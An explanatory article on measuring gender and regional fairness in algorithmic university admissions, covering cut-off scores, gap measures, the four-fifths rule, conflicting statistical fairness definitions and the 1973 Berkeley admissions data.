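# Fairness in automated admissions and scoring: gender and regional gaps in access to fields of study, and how they are measured

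## How admission by score works and how a gap in access is expressed

Universities in many countries admit applicants by score. A ministry, an exam board or the university combines each applicant's school grades and exam results using a fixed formula, ranks the applicants, and admits from the top until the places run out. Arenas and Calsamiglia (2023), in *Gender Differences in High-Stakes Performance and College Admission Policies*, list Brazil, Chile, China, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Turkey among the countries that allocate students by algorithm. Some universities have also tried rating applicants with predictive models and, more recently, language models.

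A formula removes much of an individual official's discretion, but women and men, or applicants from different regions, may still have very unequal chances of entering a given field of study. Researchers who study fairness in admissions try to measure these gaps, find out where they arise, and test ways of narrowing them.

### From grades to a cut-off score

In most of these systems people apply to a degree program, meaning a field of study at a particular university, so that economics at two universities counts as two programs. Each applicant has a composite score, a weighted sum of exam results, school grades and sometimes other items. With only two items the formula is

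composite score = w × school grades + (1 − w) × exam result

where w is the weight on grades. Countries choose very different weights. Portugal and Turkey count grades and exams equally, according to Arenas and Calsamiglia, while Brazil and South Africa go by exams alone. In Chile each program sets its own weights, and exams typically carry 60 to 80% of the total, as Li and Mourifié (2025), in *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, report. School grades average several years of work. A high-stakes exam takes place on one or a few days, and its result largely decides admission.

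Applicants also submit a list of programs in order of preference. The most common way to combine lists and scores is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Everyone first applies to the top program on their list. Each program provisionally gives its seats to its highest-scoring applicants, and the rest apply to their next choice. A program that receives new applicants compares them with the people already holding its seats and keeps the highest scorers. The rounds continue until every applicant either holds a seat or has no programs left to try, and the provisional places then become final.

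Take four applicants and two programs. Engineering has one seat and economics has two. Grades count for 40% and the exam for 60%.

| Applicant | Grades | Exam | Composite score | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 80 | 86.0 | Engineering | Economics |
| Bruno | 80 | 92 | 87.2 | Engineering | Economics |
| Clara | 90 | 70 | 78.0 | Economics | Engineering |
| Diego | 70 | 84 | 78.4 | Economics | Engineering |

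Ana and Bruno both apply to engineering first, and Bruno, who has the higher score, takes the seat. Clara and Diego take the two seats in economics. Ana then applies to economics. Her score of 86.0 is higher than both Clara's and Diego's, so Clara, who is 0.4 points behind Diego, loses her seat. Clara then applies to engineering, but her score is lower than Bruno's, so she is left without a seat.

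The cut-off score of a program is the composite score of the last applicant admitted: here 87.2 for engineering and 78.4 for economics. Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole assignment, because each applicant ends up in the highest program on their list whose cut-off they reach. (A program with empty seats has a cut-off of zero.)

If the weights are swapped, so that grades count for 60% and the exam for 40%, the scores become 89.0 for Ana, 84.8 for Bruno, 82.0 for Clara and 75.6 for Diego. Ana gets engineering, Bruno and Clara get economics, and Diego gets no place. Both women now have a place, whereas only one did under the first formula, even though nobody's grades, exam results or wishes have changed.

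An applicant's list of programs matters as much as her score. Li and Mourifié give the example of a student who likes programs 1 to 5 in that order and would rather have no place than attend program 6. She reaches the cut-offs of programs 4, 5 and 6. If she lists 2, 3, 4 and 5, she gets program 4. If she lists only program 2, she gets nothing, and if she lists 6 and then 5, she gets program 6, the one she wanted least. Many systems also limit the length of the list, so applicants have to guess which programs might admit them. The programs that applicants request in placement records may therefore differ from the ones they prefer.

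### Where a gap can arise

A difference between groups can enter at six stages. The first is preparation, meaning schooling, tutoring, and the subjects pupils take years before they apply. The second is the exam, where people who know the same material may perform differently under pressure. The third is application, when people decide whether to apply and which programs to list. The fourth is scoring, when a rule turns their results into a rank. The fifth is the decision, when an official, a committee or a model may raise, lower or override the score. The sixth is enrollment, when some of those admitted decline the place or cannot afford to take it. Each of the eight cases that follow concerns one or two of these stages.

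The scoring rule is the easiest of the six to change, and small changes can matter. In an example from Cai (2026), *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, an admissions officer gives equal weight to school grades and scores on the SAT, a US admission test, and admits the top 500 applicants. Of these, 150 are women, but the target was 200 (40%). Changing the weights to 54% and 46% may be enough to meet it. A second target, for Black applicants, may require 60% and 40%, and the officer then has to decide whether that still counts as "approximately equal" weighting. Cai also notes that when several applicants tie at the cut-off, the choice among them can change how many members of a group get in.

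### Five ways to state the same gap

Suppose that 300 women and 500 men apply to a program, which admits 60 of the women and 150 of the men.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60 / 300 and 150 / 500 | 20% for women, 30% for men |
| Rate difference | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 20% / 30% | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio | (60 / 240) / (150 / 350) | about 0.58 |
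| Female share | 300 / 800, then 60 / 210 | 37.5% of applicants, 28.6% of those admitted |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get in. The rate difference is one group's rate minus the other's, and it can be converted into a number of applicants. If women had been admitted at the men's rate, 90 would have had a place, 30 more than did. The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's. Papers on algorithmic fairness often use other names for these two measures. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls them the "statistical parity difference" and the "disparate impact ratio". Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, are only one of several formal criteria of fairness, and none of the five measures accounts for how well qualified the applicants were.

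The ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of admissions, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. In the example, 80% of women and 70% of men are rejected. Dividing the men's rejection rate by the women's gives 0.875, which makes the gap look much smaller than 0.67 does, although the decisions are the same.

The odds ratio avoids this. The odds of admission are the number admitted divided by the number rejected, which gives 0.25 for women and about 0.43 for men. Counting rejections instead of admissions only inverts the ratio of these odds. Researchers often report the odds ratio because it comes directly from logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, but readers often mistake it for a ratio of rates. The two ratios are nearly equal when few applicants get in. For example, admission rates of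 2% and 3% give a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 and an odds ratio of 0.66. But at rates of 80% and 90%, the selection-rate ratio is 0.89 and the odds ratio is 0.44.

The female share reflects both the admission decision and everything that came before it. The number of women per man among those admitted equals the number among applicants multiplied by the selection-rate ratio (0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40). If 80% of the admitted women and 90% of the admitted men enroll, the number of women per man falls to 0.36 among enrolled students. In this example, the application stage contributes slightly more to the imbalance than the decision does. Even if the program admitted both groups at the same rate, 37.5% of those admitted would be women.

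All five measures also work for regions, but with thirty provinces instead of two genders, researchers have to pick a reference region or use a summary index of inequality.

### The four-fifths rule

The most widely used threshold for deciding when a gap calls for an explanation comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and three other federal bodies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example, the women's rate would have to reach 24%, or 72 women, to meet this threshold.

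The rule is a rough screen. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can matter and a larger one may not, depending on statistical significance, whether the employer discouraged some groups from applying, and whether special recruiting made the pool unusual. The ratio also does not account for sample size. With 300 women and 500 men, a gap like the one in the example would arise by chance about once in 500 times. In a small program that admits 6 of 30 women and 15 of 50 men, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in three. The rule can also pass a gap that chance does not plausibly explain, such as rates of 27% and 30% among 80,000 applicants, where the ratio is 0.90.

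The same problem arises in recent work on hiring. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate, found one comparison out of thirty-four below the threshold, at 0.774, and warned that the rule is easily triggered with only twenty-four invented candidate profiles. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) requires both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance. It reports results for each position as well as for all positions together, because a pooled ratio can hide gaps in individual jobs. A pooled ratio for a university can likewise hide gaps in individual degree programs.

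Watkins and colleagues object more broadly to the way computer scientists have adopted the rule. US courts give more weight to significance tests. A ratio below 0.8 is not necessary for a finding of unlawful discrimination, nor is it sufficient, since an employer can still justify the practice as a business necessity. They also show that the technical literature has changed the formula. The original guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, whereas the common formula divides by the majority group's rate. If 500 women apply with a 20% success rate and 300 men with a 30% rate, the common formula gives 1.5 and does not flag the women's lower rate. This matters in admissions, where women are often the larger group.

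The guidelines' future is in doubt. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), declared them unconstitutional on the ground that they push employers toward race-based decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the Commission also planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026, but the underlying statute, which bans unjustified disparate impact, stays in force. None of these rules ever governed university admissions, where the four-fifths threshold is borrowed from employment and has no legal force.

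### Why selective programs magnify small differences

A fixed threshold such as 0.8 has a further weakness in admissions because the ratio depends heavily on how selective a program is. Suppose women's and men's scores both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. With this small difference, a man picked at random would outscore a woman picked at random about 56% of the time. The table shows what happens as the cut-off rises, measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages.

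| Cut-off | Women above it | Men above it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 8.0 points | 0.85 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 18.4% | 4.8 points | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.1 points | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.09 points | 0.52 |

A gap in average scores has a larger effect on who is admitted when the cut-off is higher. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. At a score x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, there are e^(−0.2x) women per man. This ratio is 1 at the midpoint, 0.82 one standard deviation above it and 0.67 two above, so raising the cut-off lowers the share of women among those who pass it. A difference in spread has a similar effect even when the averages are equal. If the standard deviation of men's scores is 10%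 larger than that of women's, there is 1 woman per man above a cut-off at the average, but only about 0.66 above a cut-off two of the women's standard deviations higher.

So the same exam, scored the same way, passes the four-fifths rule at a program that is easy to enter and fails it at any program that takes fewer than about a third of applicants. A lower ratio at a more selective program does not by itself show that the program treats women worse. As the ratio falls, the difference between men's and women's admission rates shrinks toward zero, so two analysts reading the same table could disagree about whether the gap grows or shrinks toward the top. Overall figures can also hide a gap at selective programs. Arenas and Calsamiglia found that giving Spain's entrance exam more weight had no effect on women's enrollment in Catalonia as a whole but reduced the number of women in the most selective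 programs.

### What the records leave out

Most of the data record gender as two categories, so the gaps in the cases below are between women and men. Even where a third category exists, it may later be dropped. In 2025 the US government removed the option to report non-binary employees from its workforce survey, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

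Admission records also include only people who applied to a program. The denominator of a selection rate therefore excludes a woman who decides at sixteen that engineering is not for her, or who leaves a program off her list because she expects to miss the cut-off. Watkins and colleagues describe the same difficulty in court cases, where the result can depend on whether one compares a fire station's staff with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City.

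The last gap in the records, and the hardest to fill, is how rejected applicants would have performed. Universities usually have results only for the students they enrolled, so they can rarely tell whether a cut-off turned away applicants who would have succeeded.

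## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Most statistical definitions of fairness take into account how applicants would do on the course, not only selection rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) that psychologists studying entrance and hiring tests in the United States worked out many of these definitions between 1966 and 1976, and that computer scientists arrived at the same formulas after 2011.

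### The testing debate of 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by federally funded bodies, including universities. Critics soon asked whether the tests that employers and universities relied on were discriminatory. They focused mostly on black applicants and paid little attention to gender.

In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied hiring, defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of getting it. But nobody can observe a chance of success, as Guion recognized. T. Anne Cleary, of the US test maker Educational Testing Service, proposed a rule that researchers could check against data. First fit a single regression line to all students:

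predicted college grade = a + b × test score

Then look at the errors within each group. The test is biased for a group if its members consistently earn higher or lower grades than the line predicts. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.8 for a test score of 600, but women with that score average 3.0 and men 2.6. The test then under-predicts women's performance, and a university that ranks applicants by score will admit too few women. Cleary thought the word "unfair" applied particularly to under-prediction. Comparing SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges, she found little evidence of bias against black students, and larger studies later found that the SAT over-predicted their grades. (The evidence on women comes up with Spain's 2010 reform.)

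Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's rule and still be used unfairly. He looked at the number of people selected and proposed that

number selected / number who would succeed

should be the same in every group. If 50% of men and 40% of women would succeed, the selection rates should stand in the proportion 5 to 4, even if that takes a different cut-off for each group.

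The two rules conflict whenever the test is imperfect and the groups would succeed at different rates. Richard Darlington showed this in 1971 by rewriting the rules as correlations. Each rule implies a "fair" correlation between group and test score. Its value depends on how strongly group and test score each correlate with success. The table gives the fair correlation under each rule when group and success correlate at 0.2, the value Darlington used, and test score and success correlate at 0.5.

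| Rule | Fair correlation between group and test score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | group–success ÷ test–success | 0.40 |
| Thorndike | group–success | 0.20 |
| No group difference in scores among people who perform equally well | group–success × test–success | 0.10 |
| No group difference in scores at all | zero | 0 |

Under Cleary's rule, a less accurate test may differ more between groups and still count as fair. If the correlation between test and success drops to 0.25, the permitted correlation with group doubles to 0.80, while under the third rule it halves to 0.05. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and success are uncorrelated. (The translation into correlations assumes normally distributed variables.)

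In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed another definition, that a fair procedure selects the same share of each group's potential successes. That year Robert Linn also described, without endorsing it, a rule that the same share of those selected from each group should succeed. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added versions that also covered the people who would fail and the people rejected. Research on such formulas then largely stopped, because nobody could say which one to use.

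### The definitions and their defenders

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the program admits the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would succeed if admitted, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | women) is the probability of admission among women.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | women) = P(D = 1 | men)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions across gender, racial or geographical groups. However, a university could satisfy it by choosing the best-prepared men and picking women at random. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) therefore argues that it is insufficient on its own. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that this can happen unintentionally, because a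 model has little data on one group. It also points out that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor if a larger share of men than women would succeed.

Conditional demographic parity compares only applicants who share some legitimate characteristic L, such as the program they applied to or their school grades:

P(D = 1 | L, women) = P(D = 1 | L, men)

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a related statistic as standard evidence in European discrimination cases. EU law sets no fixed threshold, and judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. A common statistic would give judges consistent evidence and leave the interpretation to them. The result depends on which variables L includes, as the Berkeley case shows. If L includes an advanced physics course that schools steer girls away from,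 the comparison leaves out the part of the gap caused by that steering.

Equal opportunity, the name that Hardt and colleagues gave to Cole's rule, means that women and men who would succeed have the same chance of admission:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, men)

This probability is the true positive rate (TPR). Equalized odds adds the same condition for applicants who would not succeed, whose chance of admission is the false positive rate (FPR):

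P(D = 1 | Y = 0, women) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, men)

Hardt and colleagues give admission to college as an example of a benefit to which equal opportunity applies. Their main argument is about incentives. If a university has poor information about one group, capable members of that group usually bear the cost, because the university overlooks them. Under equalized odds the university bears more of it, since it can no longer be accurate for one group and careless with another, and so has a reason to collect better data. A perfect predictor always satisfies both definitions. (ABROCA, a measure of how differently a model ranks applicants in two groups across all cut-offs, comes up with the Danish and US models.)

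Calibration means that the same score goes with the same chance of success in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, women) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, men), for every score s

Calibration is close to Cleary's rule, which remains a widely accepted standard in educational testing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give the practical argument for it. If women with a score of 80 did better than men with the same score, an admissions officer who noticed would have a reason to treat them differently. Universities that want to admit the applicants most likely to succeed need a calibrated score to identify them.

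Equal predictive value, which was Linn's rule, applies to the admitted students as a whole:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, men)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of admitted applicants who go on to earn a degree. The argument for equal PPV across groups is that a place should be equally likely to lead to a degree for anyone who receives it. Equal PPV resembles calibration, but a calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs. Suppose a program admits everyone whose chance of earning a degree is at least 60%. It takes 100 men with a 60% chance and 300 with a 90% chance, and 200 women with a 60% chance and 100 with a 90% chance. The score is calibrated for both groups, yet 82.5% of the admitted men succeed and only 70% of the admitted women. Someone who saw only those averages might conclude that the program had favored women, although it applied the same standard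 to everyone.

An outcome test compares how admitted members of two groups later perform. To avoid this mistake, it has to compare the last people admitted from each group, who in this example have a 60% chance of success whether they are women or men. Comparing women and men with the same admission score is also informative, but it checks calibration. Average results can mislead for regional groups too. Seoul National University has a regional-balance track meant to widen its geographic intake. *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (Lee, 2025) reports that students admitted through it graduated with slightly better grades than regular entrants, 3.67 against 3.61. This is good evidence that they coped with the work, but it does not establish whether the last student admitted through the track did as well as the last one admitted without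 it.

When decision-makers must equalize predictive value across groups, the most profitable way to comply is sometimes to accept the lowest scorers in one group and reject its highest scorers (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*).

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues, whose opening example is university admission, start from a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand. The procedure gives each applicant a probability of admission, and for every pair

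|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off score violates this rule. In the four-applicant example, Diego got a place in economics with 78.4 points, while Clara got no place with 78.0. Their chances of admission were 1 and 0, which individual fairness would allow only if they were as different as possible. To comply, a program would have to make the chance of admission rise gradually with the score, for instance by holding a lottery among applicants near the cut-off.

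The hard part is agreeing on how to measure the distance between applicants, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might propose a measure, which should be public and open to revision. It need not be the difference in raw scores. Some US colleges have added points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to adjusting the distance.

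### Deriving the conflict

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a program. The base rate, the share who would succeed if admitted, is 50% for men and 40% for women. In each group, the program admits 80% of the applicants who would succeed, and 80% of the students it admits succeed.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would succeed | 400 | 320 |
| Admitted, would not succeed | 100 | 80 |
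| Rejected, would have succeeded | 100 | 80 |
| Rejected, would not have succeeded | 400 | 520 |
| Total admitted | 500 | 400 |

The program admits 100 of the 500 men who would not succeed, a false positive rate of 20%. It admits 80 of the 600 women who would not succeed, a rate of 13.3%.

The difference follows from the base rates. Write p for the base rate and N for the number of applicants in a group. The program admits TPR × pN people who succeed. For each of them it also admits (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not, here one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number admitted who do not succeed, and dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants who would not succeed gives the false positive rate:

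FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For men this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for women 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.133. Chouldechova used the identity to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, meaning that they had equal PPV. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, equal PPV forces some inequality in the error rates. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so differences like those it found were unavoidable under equal PPV.

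The admissions example satisfies equal opportunity, equal predictive value and Thorndike's rule (500 men admitted for 500 potential successes, and 400 women for 400). It violates equalized odds and demographic parity, with a selection-rate ratio of exactly 0.8 for the latter. Calibration depends on the scores behind the decisions. For example, applicants might fall into three bands, with an 80%, 20% or 0% chance of success. If the top, middle and bottom bands contain 500, 500 and 0 men and 400, 400 and 200 women, admitting the top band gives the numbers in the table, and the score is calibrated.

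Now suppose the university wants equal selection rates and still has 900 places. It admits 450 of the 500 men in the top band by lot, all 400 women in the top band, and 50 women from the middle band. Alternatively, it could aim for equalized odds by bringing women's false positive rate up to the men's 20% while keeping the true positive rate at 80%. That means admitting 40 more women who will not succeed and no more who will. The simplest way to do so is to draw 40 women from the bottom band. (Replacing about 13 women from the top band with about 53 from the middle band would give the same totals.)

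| | Original rule (men / women) | Equal selection rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 500 / 400 | 450 / 450 | 500 / 440 |
| Selection rate | 50% / 40% | 45% / 45% | 50% / 44% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 72% / 82.5% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% / 13.3% | 18% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% / 80% | 80% / 73.3% | 80% / 72.7% |
| Admitted students who succeed | 720 | 690 | 720 |

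Equalizing selection rates results in 30 fewer graduates and violates every other criterion that held before. Equalized odds requires 40 more places but produces no more graduates. The university could instead gather more information about the men and reject a third of those it now admits in error. This would improve selection and lower the men's false positive rate to 13.3%. But 86% of admitted men would then succeed, compared with 80% of women, so predictive values would no longer be equal.

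A false positive in criminal justice is someone punished who would not have reoffended, while in admissions it is someone admitted who will fail, and who may not benefit much from the place. Equalizing false positive rates therefore matters less in admissions. A university that cares only about equal opportunity and equal predictive value can in principle achieve both, as the original rule does, but a single cut-off applied to real scores seldom achieves both exactly.

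Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without reference to a cut-off. They start from calibration, in the strict sense that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success in each group. They then add two conditions: people who would succeed should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would not. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The main argument is short. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate p. Let y be the average score of those who would succeed and x that of those who would not. Then

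p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same for women and men, the left side is also the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is a score with x = 0 and y = 1, which is never wrong. In the three-band example, y is 0.68 for both groups, but x is 0.32 for men and 0.21 for women. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions nearly hold, the score must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem also applies to a committee of professors who estimate applicants' chances by hand.

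Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a selective school admitting applicants from two equally skilled groups, with less precise information about one of them. When information is poor, the school's best estimate of an applicant's skill stays close to the average. Suppose two applicants both look two standard deviations above average, but the school has good evidence about the first and weak evidence about the second. It might estimate the first at 1.6 and the second at 1.0, so with a cut-off of 1.5, only the first gets in. The group with less precise information is underrepresented as a result, and its most able members are especially likely to miss out. This could easily happen to applicants from regions whose schools the university does not know.

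### When success is unobserved or badly measured

Universities rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done, so they could not fill in the whole table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. From its own records, a university can calculate selection rates and predictive values, and it can check calibration among the students it admitted, but it cannot calculate true or false positive rates, base rates or Thorndike's ratio.

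If 240 of the 600 rejected women would have succeeded, instead of 80, the true positive rate for women would be 57% (320 out of 560) instead of 80%. That would be a serious failure of equal opportunity, but the university's records would look exactly the same.

Cleary's rule has the same weakness, since college grades exist only for people who went to college. Below the cut-off, the regression line is an extrapolation. If a program sometimes admits low scorers because they impressed an interviewer, their results are a poor guide to how other low scorers would have done. Rejected applicants often study elsewhere, but success in another program is a different outcome. A program that admitted some applicants below its cut-off by lottery would get better evidence, but it would have to turn away others with higher scores.

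The measure of success may also be biased. Thorndike complained in 1971 that the discussion had assumed "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of performance. Suppose that half of women and half of men meet the standard, but examiners wrongly fail one in five of the women who meet it. The recorded base rate for women is then 40%, and the whole difference in the worked example comes from the grading. A score could predict these grades perfectly, pass every calibration test and still be unfair to women.

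Baumann simulated a similar problem for bank loans by training a model on repayment records that made one group look less creditworthy than it was. Equalizing the groups' true positive rates against those records did not equalize them against the true outcomes, but an auditor who had only the records would have judged the model fair. Demographic parity worked because it does not use recorded outcomes. However, the simulated bias was a uniform shift, and a less regular bias would have been harder to correct.

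### Why removing gender is not enough

Deleting gender from a model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, may not stop the model from treating women and men differently. Other variables, such as a surname or a school, can act as proxies, which carry information about a group without naming it. A model can use them to reconstruct much of the information the university removed.

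Deleting group membership from the data can also make matters worse. Baumann simulated admissions at a college that relies heavily on SAT scores, where one group scores lower on average. In one version of the simulation, the SAT measures skills accurately, but unequal conditions earlier in life have left that group with lower skills. In the other, both groups are equally skilled, but the SAT understates the skills of the lower-scoring group. Baumann trained a model to predict success in each version, with and without access to group membership.

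When the skills really differed, deleting group membership had no effect, because the SAT scores already reflected the difference. Enforcing equal selection rates closed the admissions gap, but it reduced accuracy and widened the gaps in true positive rates and predictive values.

When the test was biased, the model that was given each applicant's group lost a little accuracy but was not unfair by any of the measures. Without that information, it was less accurate and unfair by all of them. For example, if an exam marks every woman down by five points, a model that is given applicants' gender can learn from past results that a woman with 75 points does as well as a man with 80. Without gender, it has to treat a woman and a man with 75 points the same, so the exam's bias carries over into the admission decisions.

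Deleting group membership did help in the loan simulation, where the bias was in the recorded outcomes, because the model could no longer learn the false difference. Whether to remove gender therefore depends on where the bias is. That may be unclear from the data alone, because lower scores for one group look much the same whether the test is biased or the preparation was unequal.

Equal outcomes do not guarantee equal treatment either. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) notes that a model may select groups at equal rates because it favors a group on one variable and penalizes it on another. Ferrara proposes a stricter definition, equal treatment. An auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict applicants' group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance,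 the groups are not being treated equally. However, the model that corrected the biased exam would fail this test because it adjusted women's scores based on their gender.

### Values and causes

One reply to the incompatibility results is that selection rates, true positive rates and predictive values measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them all to be equal across groups, and the conflict reveals no defect in the measures. Choosing between them is a matter of values. Test researchers came to this view in the 1970s. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and had to be dealt with openly. Darlington wanted policymakers to state how much accuracy they would give up for a more balanced intake, and Petersen and Novick proposed assigning explicit values to the possible outcomes and maximizing the total.

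The choice of definition also depends on beliefs about the world. Someone who thinks exam results reflect real ability will probably prefer calibration, while someone who thinks the groups are equally able and the exam distorts this has good reason to want equal selection rates. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, makes a similar point with an admissions panel that believes one group has faced more adversity. That belief supports either adopting a group criterion or comparing individuals and allowing for the adversity each has faced.

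This reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves open who should choose the criterion. Wachter and colleagues worry that a software developer who builds one criterion into a system takes over a decision that belongs to the courts. Politics also limits the choice, because meeting most of these criteria requires different cut-offs for different groups. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking test-takers only against others of their own ethnic group, and after a heated dispute Congress banned the practice in 1991.

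A more serious objection is that group criteria do not explain why base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own definition, using two invented cases. In the first, a score uses group membership directly or through a stand-in, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the score uses only something that affects the outcome and happens to differ between groups, such as wealth in the case of a loan. Many people would call the first score discriminatory and the second reasonable, yet group, score and outcome can be related in exactly the same way in both cases. No test based on only those three quantities can tell the cases apart, and every criterion in this section uses only those three or fewer, except individual fairness, conditional demographic parity and equal treatment. Causal definitions, which the Berkeley case introduces, try to separate such cases by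 adding assumptions about what influences what.

An admissions policy that ignores the causes of a gap between groups can miss the people it is meant to help. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) models a selective college that gives extra credit to applicants from underrepresented minorities, some from a rich region and some from a poor one. The policy narrows the gap between minority and other applicants, but it helps minority applicants from the rich region more than those from the poor region, because more of them were already close to the cut-off.

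Lee would measure disadvantage directly instead. Under this rule, applicants below the middle of the socioeconomic scale receive a small bonus, and those whose adjusted score reaches the normal cut-off get additional places, so no other applicant loses a place. Lee tried this on the test results of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds, with a cut-off at the top 10%. The largest bonus was 7.5 points, on a scale where scores typically vary by about 100 points. Between four and nine more students got in, depending on the size of the bonus.

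## Berkeley, 1973: a gap that depends on which applicants are compared

The best-known gap in university admissions comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study, and the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.78. At the men's rate, it would have admitted more than 400 additional women. With nearly 13,000 applicants, chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Each of Berkeley's 101 departments chose its own students, and the university did not rank applicants on a common score.

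In May 1969, a Berkeley faculty committee drew attention to how differently academia treated women and noted that only 15 of the university's full professors were women, according to the UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy*. When the 1973 admissions figures came in, an associate dean feared a lawsuit, and the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine them. No one ever sued, according to the Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), which describes a search for the court's opinion in the lawsuit that many textbooks mention.

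Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published their analysis in *Science* in 1975. They expected to find the departments responsible for the gap. Of the 85 they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. At the usual 5% level, about four of 85 would look biased by chance. When they pooled the comparisons within departments, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favor of women. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants, such as English, and men to departments that were easier to get into, such as mechanical engineering.

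### The six largest departments

Most later analyses use only the six largest departments, whose names the university removed. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give the admission rates for these departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from their statistics textbook. The six departments had 4,526 applicants, just over a third of the total, and their combined gap between men's and women's admission rates is wider than the gap for Berkeley as a whole.

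| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) | 0.35 |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) | 0.80 |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) | 1.13 |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) | 0.92 |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) | 1.22 |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) | 0.83 |
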